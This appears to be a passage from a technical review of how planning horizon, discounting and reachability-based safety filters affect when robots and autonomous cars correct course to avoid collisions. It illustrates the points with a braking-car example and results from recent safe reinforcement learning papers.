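Longer horizons made the robot turn earlier and use less effort. Going from 7 to 15 steps reduced the effort by 6%, but going from 15 to 30 reduced it by only 0.1% and took about 30% more computing time. In all three successful runs, the robot passed right along the edge of the obstacle, since nothing in its objective rewarded keeping a distance. Even with 30 steps, it visibly turned only when it was close.

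Zeng and colleagues also kept the barrier condition the same and changed only the horizon. With a one-step horizon, the robot turned late and did not reach its goal in the simulated time, but it turned earlier and arrived when the horizon was eight steps.

Some designs use different responses for different horizons. *SAFER* (2022), a collision-avoidance system for mobile robots, applies maximum braking when it predicts a collision within a short look-ahead. If the predicted collision is beyond that but within a longer look-ahead, a learned policy supplies a corrective command instead.

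### Discounting as a horizon

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no explicit horizon, but its discount factor has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that is 20 steps away counts as 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. At 40 steps, it counts as 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the same penalty counts as 82 at 20 steps and 67 at 40.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves that, for one kind of safety estimate, the discounted safety value equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, where the run has the same chance of ending at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that chance is 10%, so runs last 10 steps on average. Only 12% last long enough to include a crash 20 steps away.

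The penalty for a crash gains weight as the car approaches the lorry, so an agent with γ = 0.9 may still brake in time. But discounting also makes late, hard braking look cheaper than it is. Suppose the agent pays a discomfort penalty at each step, equal to the square of its braking rate. From 40 m away, it can brake at 1.25 m/s² for 80 steps, or coast for 30 steps and then brake at 5 m/s² for 20 steps. The total discomfort is:

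| Plan | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking from 40 m | 125 | 86 | 15.6 |
| Full braking from 10 m | 500 | 337 | 9.3 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the plan that causes four times as much discomfort, because most of the discomfort comes later. It brakes late because that is the best policy for the objective it was given, even though it detects the lorry without trouble and its predictions can be perfect.

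Discounting also raises the penalty per step needed to deter a crash, which was 7.2 points at 10 m/s with γ = 0.9. The general bound on this penalty, C, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The bound grows exponentially with H*, and so with speed. At 20 m/s with γ = 0.9, the car earns up to 2 points per step and needs 40 steps to stop, which raises the bound to about 133. With γ = 0.99, it only rises from 0.22 to about 1.

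Besides causing crashes, a short planning horizon can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent that can either reach its goal in five moves, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or circle forever at a cost of 1 per move. Without discounting, the goal costs 15 and the cycle's cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal costs 11.4 and the cycle only 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal. At 0.95, the goal costs 13.1 and the cycle 20, so the agent goes to the goal. The paper draws the more hopeful conclusion that choosing the discount factor carefully can prevent the problem.

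### Learning from contact alone

Suppose the car starts braking fully 9 m from the lorry and crashes. It incurs the cost only on contact, after a series of correct braking actions. The mistake was coasting past the 10 m mark, at a step with no cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) studies this situation in recorded data, including simulated highway driving. Each recording stops at the first unsafe step and has a single label showing that a violation occurred, but not which earlier decisions contributed to it.

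A cost critic, which predicts future cost, can account for hazards beyond the planning horizon. It learns by adjusting its estimate for each state towards the cost of the next step plus its estimate for the following state. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that these updates pass the cost of violations back to earlier states, so safe states that lead to unsafe ones can already have a high predicted cost.

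The critic needs crashes to learn which earlier states lead to a collision. In the simplest version, it updates its estimate for each state once per run, in the order in which the car visits them. If the car coasts into the lorry at 10 m/s, the first crash changes only the estimate for the state 1 m away. The second crash extends the change to 2 m, and the estimate at the point of no return first changes after ten crashes. Algorithms that replay stored experience or update over several steps at once need fewer crashes. A fully trained agent therefore need not brake late when only contact incurs a cost, but if an agent has had few crashes, its critic will predict a collision only when the car is close to the lorry.

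A graded cost doesn't necessarily start earlier than a fixed one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives some hazards a fixed cost on collision and others a cost that grows as the agent moves deeper into the hazard region. The graded cost measures severity, but it still starts only at the edge of the hazard.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) makes the cost start before a collision. For a car that has to swerve, the cost is zero inside a learned set of safe states and rises to at most 1 once the car leaves it. If the set were accurate, the braking car's cost would start 10 m from the lorry instead of on contact. The immediate cost would still be zero at 11 m, and 10 m is too late for gentle braking.

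### A robot arm with an early and a late filter

Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, compared two filters on a real robot arm, one that looks ahead and one that doesn't. The arm had learned three tasks from human demonstrations: placing a bottle on a shelf, pouring, and laying down an upright plate. Its policy gives a velocity for every pose and always leads towards the end of the task. Vats et al. placed a spherical obstacle in the way and added each filter to the same policy, without retraining.

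The distance barrier uses only the present gap between the gripper and a safety buffer around the obstacle. The other filter computes a reachability value:

V(x) = the smallest gap along the path that the policy would follow from x

To find it, the filter simulates the policy forward from the arm's present pose x. It doesn't need to simulate forever, because the policy brings the arm close to its goal within a known time, and the goal is clear of the obstacle. If V is negative, the present course leads into the buffer, and the filter starts to correct it however far away the obstacle still is. These were the results:

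| Measure | Task | Reachability filter | Distance barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of correction before closest approach | Bottle | 2.12 s | 0.11 s |
| | Pouring | 1.11 s | 0.12 s |
| | Plate | 0.86 s | 0.12 s |
| Jerk of the commanded motion (m/s³) | Bottle | 163 | 460 |
| | Pouring | 281 | 1,104 |
| | Plate | 85 | 92 |
| Distance travelled along the obstacle | Bottle | 13.6 cm | 34.8 cm |
| | Pouring | 34.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
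| | Plate | 20.9 cm | 33.3 cm |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it measures abruptness. The early filter cut jerk by about two thirds for the bottle and three quarters for pouring, but by only 8% for the plate, although it acted much earlier there too. The arm had no collisions with either filter in use. The experiment supports the claim that late corrections tend to be abrupt, but it isn't evidence that they are less safe.

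The comparison is limited because Vats and colleagues give one figure per task and filter, without a spread over repeated runs, and report only one setting for the distance barrier. A stricter setting would have made the barrier act earlier, as a smaller α does for the car's distance barrier, so some of the difference in timing may come from tuning.

Looking ahead can also prevent unnecessary corrections. In a simulated test, the policy's path passed close to an obstacle without touching it. The reachability filter never intervened. The distance barrier intervened in 4% of steps, and an older method that bends the path around obstacles did so in 28%.

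When a safety filter brakes depends on which policy its reachability value assumes. Vats and colleagues calculate the value along the path the existing policy would take. For a car whose policy is to coast, that value is negative as soon as the lorry is in the path, at 40 m or more. A value that assumes the best possible braking stays positive until the lorry is 10 m away. A filter that waits for this best-case value to reach zero will always brake at the last moment, however far ahead it can calculate.

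In another test, a person moved a hand-held sphere into the arm's path. The filter steered the arm around it in the two tasks shown, but Vats and colleagues did not run the distance barrier for comparison. The filter recalculated V from the sphere's latest position 100 times a second, so it predicted the arm's motion but not the sphere's.

### A safety critic with an adjustable horizon

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, varied the horizon itself. Their hazard is a fall. A walking robot may scuff a foot or land badly and only fall several steps later, so a filter that checks one step at a time may miss the beginning of the fall. They trained a safety critic to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps, and used it in a filter:

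1. Record the robot's runs. Label each state safe if the run does not end in failure within the next H steps, and unsafe otherwise.
2. Train five networks to predict the label. Unsafe examples lose 5% of their weight for every step between the state and the failure, because an early label is less reliable. Further terms keep the predictions smooth and consistent from one step to the next.
3. Take 80% of the training examples from a separate store of unsafe experience, to prevent forgetting.
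4. Combine the five predictions pessimistically, by averaging the lowest ones.
5. At run time, change the policy's action by the smallest amount that stops the predicted safety from falling too quickly. The filter accepts a larger shortfall when the five networks disagree.

The filter stays on while the policy trains, and training penalizes the policy for proposing actions that the filter has to change. In the main version, the critic evaluates a state and an action together. An alternative evaluates only states and relies on the simulator's model to predict the next one. The alternative did worse when Ju and colleagues pushed the robot, because the model no longer matched the robot's motion and sometimes caused false alarms, but it did better with frequent noise in the actions.

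Ju and colleagues trained the critic on flat ground using a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They tested the system on flat and uneven ground, with random noise in the robot's actions or with pushes twice as strong as usual. Without a filter, the policy's success rate fell quickly, especially under action noise. Adding a learned barrier function helped, and the new critic kept the success rate highest.

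The ablation, a test that changes one part of a system at a time, compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps with five training runs each. The robot makes 50 decisions a second, so these horizons last 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 s. Every horizon gave better results than no filter. With one step, the robot's success rate fell more as the disturbances grew stronger. With 50 steps, the filter became too cautious, which lowered the return and, in some conditions, the success rate. A horizon of 25 steps was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate over a wide range of disturbances and a higher return than 50 steps.

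Ju and colleagues attribute the decline at 50 steps to training, where longer horizons make the labels noisier and the critic overfits to the training conditions. For example, if someone pushes the robot and it falls 40 steps after a stable stride, a 50-step horizon labels that stride unsafe, although nothing in the stride indicated that the push was coming. A 25-step horizon labels it safe. The weighting reduces this problem but also limits how far ahead the critic can predict falls, since a fall 25 steps away has a weight of 0.28 and one 50 steps away only 0.08.

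The critic also warned earlier than a predictor modelled on SafeFall, a system that makes humanoid robots fall in a less damaging way. On flat ground, it raised the alarm 30 steps before a failure on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall-style predictor. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. Much of the difference arises because SafeFall's training labels mark only the last 0.1 s before a fall as unsafe. That leaves enough time to trigger a protective fall, but little time to prevent the fall.

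The new critic warned earlier but raised more false alarms. On flat ground it missed 8% of failures, compared with 17% for SafeFall, and raised false alarms in 7% of safe cases, compared with 2% for SafeFall. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of about 62% that the paper reports for both, so the comparison needs some caution.

The paper's list of settings gives the horizon H as 5, which is not one of the four values in the ablation. The main results probably used 25, since warnings 25 to 30 steps ahead would be surprising from a critic with a horizon of 5. The ablation measured success and return, so it is evidence about corrections that come too late or too often. It did not test whether corrections were more abrupt at short horizons.

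### When a short horizon is enough

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid, moving one cell at a time, and then put new obstacles across its route. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacles. Their own shield simulates the agent and the shield together over N further steps and updates the agent's estimates of which moves are best. With N = 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps, but simulating one further step (N = 1) was enough for it to find the shortest way round.

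Lengthening the horizon from N = 1 to N = 2 helped only slightly, reducing the agent's excess steps over the best route from 6% to 5%, averaged over several starting cells, while computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 s. In a second grid, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. An agent with N = 1 set off on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and reached the goal four steps sooner than an agent that had retrained with the closed gate.

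No shielded agent collided at any horizon, because a fallback controller checked every action before the agent carried it out. The horizon affected only the quality of the route. Checking one step ahead is enough for safety here because the agent has no momentum and can stop immediately in any cell. LaValle notes that for systems without drift, meaning those that stay put when they do nothing, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacle itself.

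Moving obstacles would change this even on a grid. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid. A shield that had to keep the agent out of all 25 would leave it very little room to move.

Even if a robot with momentum rarely collides with people, its planning horizon may be too short, because the people may be getting out of its way. Fraichard reviewed tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in museums, exhibitions and a railway station without noticeable collision problems. Some of their avoidance methods treated moving people as stationary, and another ignored collisions more than a fixed time ahead. He conjectured that these robots had avoided collisions only because the people around them moved aside.

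A one-step check can also account for a long horizon. The stopping-distance barrier evaluates only the next step, but its formula includes the 20 steps of braking that may follow. A trained policy that doesn't plan at all can also account for long-term consequences if it learned from them in training. The number of steps a system simulates at run time can therefore underestimate its effective horizon.

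### A lorry that appears at 10 m

Suppose a lorry pulls out of a side road and stops 10 m ahead of the car. The car has to brake at 5 m/s² whether its horizon is 10, 40 or 1,000 steps. For the constant-speed planner, the distance available for braking is the shorter of the horizon and the distance at which the lorry becomes visible:

| Lorry visible from | 10-step horizon | 20-step horizon | 40-step horizon |
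|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 25 m | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

Hard braking alone therefore does not prove that the planning horizon was short. In the bottom row, the car could have braked more gently only if it had approached the side road more slowly. To tell whether a short horizon was the cause, a test has to measure the delay between when the hazard first became detectable and when the correction began.

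A short planning horizon makes corrections late and abrupt in machines with momentum, when the hazard can be detected early enough to avoid. If the horizon is shorter than the time the machine needs to stop, it reacts too late. If the horizon is just long enough, the machine has to brake as hard as it can. A longer horizon allows a gentler correction, but only as far ahead as the predictions remain reliable, and the agent will use the extra time only if its objective favors gentle braking.

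## Ways to see further ahead

A planner can extend its horizon by simulating more steps, but the search grows exponentially. The car needs 20 steps to stop from 10 m/s. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 plans of 5 steps and 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. The methods in this section avoid most of that search. Some check a single backup manoeuvre or use a learned estimate of what happens after a short plan ends. Others change what the agent learns from, so that a policy acts earlier without planning.

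### A verified backup manoeuvre

Model predictive shielding (MPS) is a safety filter that checks whether the agent could still rescue itself after its next action. The designer supplies a model of the system and a backup policy, such as full braking. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure at each step:

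1. Take the action that the learned policy proposes and predict the next state.
2. From that state, simulate the backup policy for N steps. If the agent ends up somewhere it can remain safe, such as standing still and clear of obstacles, the predicted state is recoverable.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

An agent that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, because the filter approves a proposed action only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the backup policy never leaves the recoverable states. This argument requires an exact, deterministic model. If standing still counts as safe, it also requires that nothing runs into a stationary agent.

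If the car's policy keeps coasting towards the parked lorry at 10 m/s, the filter allows it when the lorry is 11.5 m away but brakes fully at 10.5 m. It then keeps overriding the policy until the car stops just behind the lorry.

For this check, N must cover the car's full stopping time. Such a long simulation is practical because it follows one sequence of actions instead of comparing many. The filter prevents the crash, but it still brakes as late and as hard as possible. Like other filters, it can also leave the car stuck behind the lorry.

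### Planning the recovery

Banerjee and colleagues measure this loss as recovery regret. In each state where the filter intervenes, they compare the best return still available with the best return available after one backup action. Their dynamic version of MPS reduces the regret by planning the intervention. It keeps the test for recoverable states, but when a proposal fails the test, a planner searches for the n actions that maximise

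r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

while passing only through recoverable states. Q is the learned policy's estimate of the return from the end of the plan onwards. The agent carries out the first action and then starts again from step 1. If the planner finds no plan, the agent uses the backup policy.

If the lane beside it is free, the car can start changing lanes as long as full braking would still stop it in time at every point of the plan. The plan may be too short to include passing the lorry, but a well-trained Q assigns a higher value to being in the free lane than to standing still.

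The planner also helps train the policy. After each intervention, the agent stores the rejected action with a large penalty and the planned action with the reward it earned. The agent therefore learns what to do instead of the unsafe action, whereas ordinary MPS teaches it only to stop.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that, given unlimited search, the regret in any state is at most 2Bγⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, n is the number of steps planned ahead, and B is the largest error in Q among the states that a plan can reach. With γ = 0.99 and the five-step plans of their main experiments, γⁿ is about 0.95, so planning reduces the bound by only 5% and most of the foresight has to come from an accurate Q.

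They tested the method on eight navigation tasks with moving obstacles, with five training runs each. In the hardest task, the robot had to reach a goal inside two thick rotating walls, each with one small opening. The table compares four of the tasks, two with a robot that can accelerate in any direction and two with a two-wheeled robot:

| Task | Interventions per run, MPS | Interventions per run, dynamic MPS | Return, MPS | Return, dynamic MPS |
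|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Thick rotating walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Thick rotating walls, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

In the second task, ordinary MPS pushed the robot back outside the first wall whenever it tried to enter, and by the end of training most of its policies couldn't get past that wall. Over all eight tasks, planning reduced the average number of interventions per run from 90 to 21. The exception is the third row, where the planner helped little and the policy still depended heavily on the filter.

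CPO, a Lagrange multiplier method and a fixed penalty all had negative returns on these eight tasks. They had learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. On a simpler task with one stationary obstacle in the way, the multiplier method had a higher return than dynamic MPS (34.1 against 20.2), but it also had about six violations per run.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planning horizon on the task with thick walls. A horizon of one step didn't work. Nine steps led to good performance sooner than five, but both ended at the same level. This fits the role of Q, since a longer plan helps most while Q's estimate at the end of the plan is still poor.

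### The safety Bellman equation

A single backup manoeuvre can miss other ways out. If a car is too close to stop but could still swerve, a filter based on full braking treats the situation as lost. A reachability value can cover every possible manoeuvre. Let m(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. For a fixed policy, the reachability value V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

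V(s) = min(m(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the next state. The equation holds because the worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin later. If the agent acts as safely as it can, V(s′) is the highest value that any available action leads to. Many papers reverse the signs, so that positive values mean danger and the minimum becomes a maximum.

With the best possible braking, the car's value is V = D − v²/10, the stopping-distance barrier from the discussion of safety filters. If a policy approaches at 10 m/s and starts full braking 12 m from the lorry, V is 2 m throughout the approach, even when the lorry is still 40 m away.

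Learning V from this equation is difficult because the equation also has false solutions. If the margin never falls below −1, then V = −1 in every state satisfies it exactly, even on an empty road. Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019 that has only one solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min(m(s), V(s′))

Discounting makes the value short-sighted again, though. Suppose the margin is 1 while the car is clear of the lorry and −1 once they are in contact. Then V equals 1 − 2γᵏ at k steps before contact. With γ = 0.9, V turns negative only 6 steps before contact, after the point of no return at 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, it turns negative 68 steps before. Algorithms therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but the closer γ is to 1, the less the discount stabilises learning.

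### Learning from many steps at once

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, avoid this trade-off by changing the target that the network learns to predict. The discounted method updates V(s) from the next state alone, so information about a fall moves back by only one step per update. Their method uses a longer stretch of the recording:

1. Draw a random number of steps, n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps.
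2. Find the worst margin over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, compare it with the current estimate of V at the end of the stretch, and keep the worse of the two. Otherwise, ignore the estimate.
4. Move V(s) towards the result.

Ignoring the estimate some of the time has the same stabilising effect as discounting. In theory, each round of updates over all states multiplies the largest error in V by at most (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). With λ and δ both at 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the discounted method with γ = 0.99. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. In practice, recordings have finite length, so the longest stretches are missing and the learned value can be biased.

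Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a walking policy that they had already trained. They disturbed the robot at the start of each simulated run and measured how early V predicted a failure. A score of 100% means that V predicted the failure from the beginning of the run:

| Test | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.5 | Discounted one-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 100.0% | 56.5% | 22.1% |
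| Simulation, slopes and stairs | 97.9% | 52.4% | 21.9% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 99.4% | 44.8% | 22.6% |
| Real robot, pushes | 80.9% | 84.3% | 62.1% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.6% | 48.8% | 13.5% |

A value that always predicted failure would also score 100%. The low average error in V makes that explanation unlikely, but the main results don't include a separate false alarm rate.

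The longer look-ahead lost its advantage when people pushed the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy readings from the robot's own sensors made its distant future hard to predict. The longer look-ahead still helped with thrown balls, which follow smooth paths and were tracked by a motion-capture system. The researchers recommend an average look-ahead close to the usual time between a disturbance and a failure.

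The method evaluates an existing policy and doesn't choose actions. To prevent the predicted falls, the robot would need a recovery policy or a planner that uses V.

### A reachability value at the end of each plan

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*. The planner works like ordinary model predictive control but also requires V to be at least zero in the final state of every plan. The agent can then remain safe after the plan ends, even though the planner doesn't work out how.

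If V is exact and the agent starts in a safe state, the planner always has a valid plan, whatever the horizon. After the agent carries out the first action, the rest of the old plan is still valid and ends in a state where V is at least zero. Some action leads from there to another such state, and adding it to the end gives a complete new plan, though the planner may find a better one.

For the car, the condition means that D − v²/10 must be at least zero at the end of each plan. A planner with a five-step horizon can then stop in time, whereas without the condition it would not react until a crash was unavoidable. The car may still brake abruptly. Even with a penalty for discomfort, a five-step planner would keep coasting, because most of the braking it could soften lies beyond its horizon. Since V measures only safety, the planner would also need an estimate of later discomfort to brake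 gently, the kind Q provides in dynamic MPS.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm with seven joints, which had to carry a heavy load past an obstacle with weakened motors. Its state has 14 variables, too many to compute V exactly, so they trained a neural network to approximate it and required V to be at least 0.05 instead of zero. They compared the planner with ordinary model predictive control and with a safety filter that used the same V. These are the shares of 100 simulated trials without a collision:

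| Horizon | No end condition | End condition on V | Filter using V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (0.24 s) | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps (0.32 s) | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 steps (0.40 s) | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 steps (0.48 s) | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 steps (0.60 s) | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The end condition helped most when the horizon was short. It added 27 percentage points at 6 steps but only 4 at 15 steps, and a 4-point difference is too small to mean much in 100 trials. Extending the plain planner from 6 to 10 steps helped about as much as adding the end condition.

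The filter did at least as well as the end condition at every horizon except the longest, so these simulations don't show that planning with V is safer than correcting actions afterwards. On the real arm, with a virtual obstacle, the new planner avoided collisions in 8 of 10 trials, the filter in 4 and the plain planner in 3. The new planner's advantage was larger than in simulation, but each method had only ten trials.

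In theory, the planner should succeed 100% of the time, but it fell well short of that. Wang and colleagues traced 72 of its 83 failures in simulation to the optimiser. In these cases, the network still rated the arm's state as safe, but the optimiser didn't find a plan that met the end condition, and a collision followed. The condition is hard to satisfy numerically because the learned V can change steeply from one state to the next.

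### A reachability value as a training cost

A reachability value can also be used during training, before the agent is in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses one as the cost signal. The value comes from recordings of more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres that five professional drivers made in a real car. With mirrored and shifted copies added, the recordings yielded about 4.4 million data points.

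The safety margin combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a spin. This matters on the slippery test surface, where a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 38 m to stop and may have to swerve. The simulated car held its speed and could avoid a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead only by steering.

None of the three versions, each trained with ten random seeds, collided. With the reachability cost and a PID multiplier, the car also reached its target beyond the obstacle in every run without leaving the road or turning too far. It did so in 90% of runs with the ordinary multiplier update, and in 70% with a cost based only on the present margin. The reachability value therefore helped the car recover after the swerve, but the test was too easy to show whether that value prevents collisions.

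In a test with a real car at about 15 m/s, the trained policy steered more gently than a planner that followed a precomputed path. The largest steering angle was 5.0°, compared with 11.3° for the planner, and the peak turning rate was 15.5° per second, compared with 32.1°. Foresight should produce smoother corrections like these, but this was a single comparison between two entirely different controllers, so the reachability value may not explain the difference.

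### Learning from imagined failures

The algorithm from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* lets the agent practise failing in a learned model:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and store the experience.
2. Train several neural networks to predict the next state from the present state and action.
3. Start from stored states and let the policy act in the learned model for H steps. If an imagined run fails, it incurs the permanent per-step penalty C.
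4. Train the policy and its estimates of return on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined experience.

The designer has to specify which states are failures, such as a collision or a fall, but not which states lead to them. The model has to identify those, so the horizon H should be at least H*, the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation (20 steps for the car at 10 m/s).

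If H is only 10, an imagined run that starts just past the point of no return ends before the crash, so it contains no penalty. Runs that start closer to the lorry do contain the penalty, and the estimates of return can carry it back to earlier states. The agent can therefore still detect the danger with a short H, but it relies more on those estimates.

The safety proof assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent prepares for the worst state in the set. Under these assumptions, the agent's preferred action is safe if at least one action has a worst-case return no lower than the return of the least rewarding safe future. In practice, preparing for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so the researchers instead averaged over the networks' predictions, a version the proof doesn't cover.

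The tests used four simulated robots that had to run without falling or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. The agent's returns were similar to or higher than those of several model-free methods, with far fewer safety violations. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning. An agent with the same kind of model but no penalty had more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

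The comparison may overstate the benefit of imagination. The competing methods used safety critics with discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which give a failure five steps ahead less than 8% of the weight of an immediate one. Those values were chosen by tuning, but no value above 0.7 was tried. With discount factors this low, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the learned model and how much from looking further ahead.

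The tests used H = 10, which worked slightly better than H = 5. A longer H covers more of the path to a failure, but it also feeds the model its own predictions more often, and their errors accumulate.

### A danger signal in the multiplier update

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier responds to costs that the agent has already incurred. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried to make it respond to danger before a collision. Their system, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a text. At each step of a simulated car race, CLIP compares the camera image with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier. The result is a danger score between 0 and 1. The multiplier update becomes

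λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035(J_C − d) + 0.01(c̄ − 0.5))

where c̄ is the average danger score since the last update. The second term is the ordinary update, and the third is the anticipatory one. The agent also earns a bonus when the image matches descriptions of safe driving.

The last component, confidence gating, multiplies the image signals by a weight that is close to 1 when CLIP clearly matches the image to either the safe or the dangerous descriptions, and close to 0 when the image is ambiguous.

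The main test was a track with eight barriers. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, every step in contact with a barrier cost 1, and the limit was 25. These are the average results at the end of training:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier, no images | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| PID multiplier, no images | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary multiplier with image bonus | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| The same with the anticipatory term | 63.8 | 40.2 |
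| The same with confidence gating as well | 31.8 | 22.5 |

The anticipatory term alone reduced the cost by 0.5, far less than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 6 for one method and 13 for the other. The effect was probably small because the formula gives the term little weight. Even a danger score of 1 at every step would raise λ by only 0.005 per update, while a cost of 40 raises it by 0.525 through the ordinary term. Tetteh and Fleming report that λ rose faster in training with the anticipatory term, but that made almost no difference to the final cost.

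The average danger score may also be a poor measure of danger. A score of 0.5 corresponds to zero similarity between image and text, so any positive similarity pushes λ up. On a driving task with dense traffic, the average score was about 0.60 in all five training runs, although the final multipliers ranged from 0.10 to 0.93. Because the average hardly varies, it acts more like a constant upward push on λ than a warning.

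Confidence gating brought the cost under the limit but halved the return. The two rows are not directly comparable, because the gated result comes from five training runs with a calibrated gate and the ungated result comes from three. When Tetteh and Fleming compared both versions on the same three random seeds, gating reduced the cost from 40.2 to 30.5, still above the limit, and the return from 63.8 to 48.4.

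The returns need to be interpreted with caution because they may include the image bonus, which has a weight of 0.1 per step and can add as much as 100 points to a run. Agents that received this bonus without gating had returns of about 64 on all three tracks, from the empty one to the one with eight barriers, while agents without any image signal never exceeded 2. If the returns include the bonus, they may mostly measure how safe the images looked to CLIP, and only weakly measure progress round the track. Gating shrinks the bonus directly, which would explain part of the fall to 31.8.

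Any such term can change λ only when the algorithm updates it, which happens once every 2,000 steps, or two full runs. If the danger score rises a few steps before the car hits a barrier, λ doesn't change until long after the collision. The early warning can only make the policy more cautious in future runs. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the update is too slow for vehicles that suddenly cut in.

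Tetteh and Fleming also compared the full system with an ordinary multiplier method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, after correcting an overlap between training and test scenarios. In medium traffic, the share of test runs with a cost more than four times the limit fell from 41% to 26%. In easy traffic it rose from 30% to 35%, and in hard traffic it was almost unchanged, at 33% and 31%. Only the difference in medium traffic was statistically significant. Their explanation is that merging vehicles in medium traffic are visible for several steps before a collision, while in easy traffic the camera rarely shows a collision coming. Because the ordinary method had no image signals, the improvement could have come from the bonus or the gating instead of the anticipatory term.

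### Model error, caution and computing time

Looking further ahead makes an agent depend more on its predictions. Suppose the car's model assumes a braking deceleration of 5.5 m/s², 10% more than the real 5 m/s². When the car brakes from 10 m/s, the predicted position is wrong by 2.5 mm after one step and by 25 cm after ten. The predicted stopping point is 91 cm short of the real one. A backup check based on this model approves a state 9.1 m from the lorry, but the real car, braking from there, hits the lorry at about 3 m/s.

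A designer can guard against this by assuming weaker brakes. If the model uses 4.5 m/s², the filter keeps at least 11.1 m free at 10 m/s, and the real car stops about a metre earlier than it has to. This extra margin is small when it covers one well-understood error, but it becomes much larger when the uncertainty concerns other people's movements, because the region a pedestrian or vehicle could reach grows with every step of the horizon.

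The agent evaluates a learned value once instead of simulating every step, so errors don't accumulate at run time. The value's errors come from training and are harder to correct with a margin. Wang and colleagues found that raising the threshold on V above 0.05 could backfire, because a stricter end condition is harder for the optimiser to meet. The labels can also make a learned value too cautious, as they did with the 50-step safety critic that Ju and colleagues tested.

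The computing costs fall at different times:

| Method | Computing time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic MPS | 0.4 s per planned intervention | In use |
| End condition on V | 29–35 ms per plan, compared with 10–23 ms without it | In use |
| Imagined failures | Up to 72 hours per training run on one graphics processor | Training |
| CLIP danger signal | About 15% more training time | Training |

A car at 10 m/s covers 4 m in 0.4 s, so dynamic MPS would need much faster code to drive one. Banerjee and colleagues ran unoptimised code on a single processor core and expect optimisation to make it much faster. The planner also runs less often as the policy learns to avoid interventions. For the robot arm, the average planning time fits within the 40 ms between decisions, but it varies so much that some plans would take longer.

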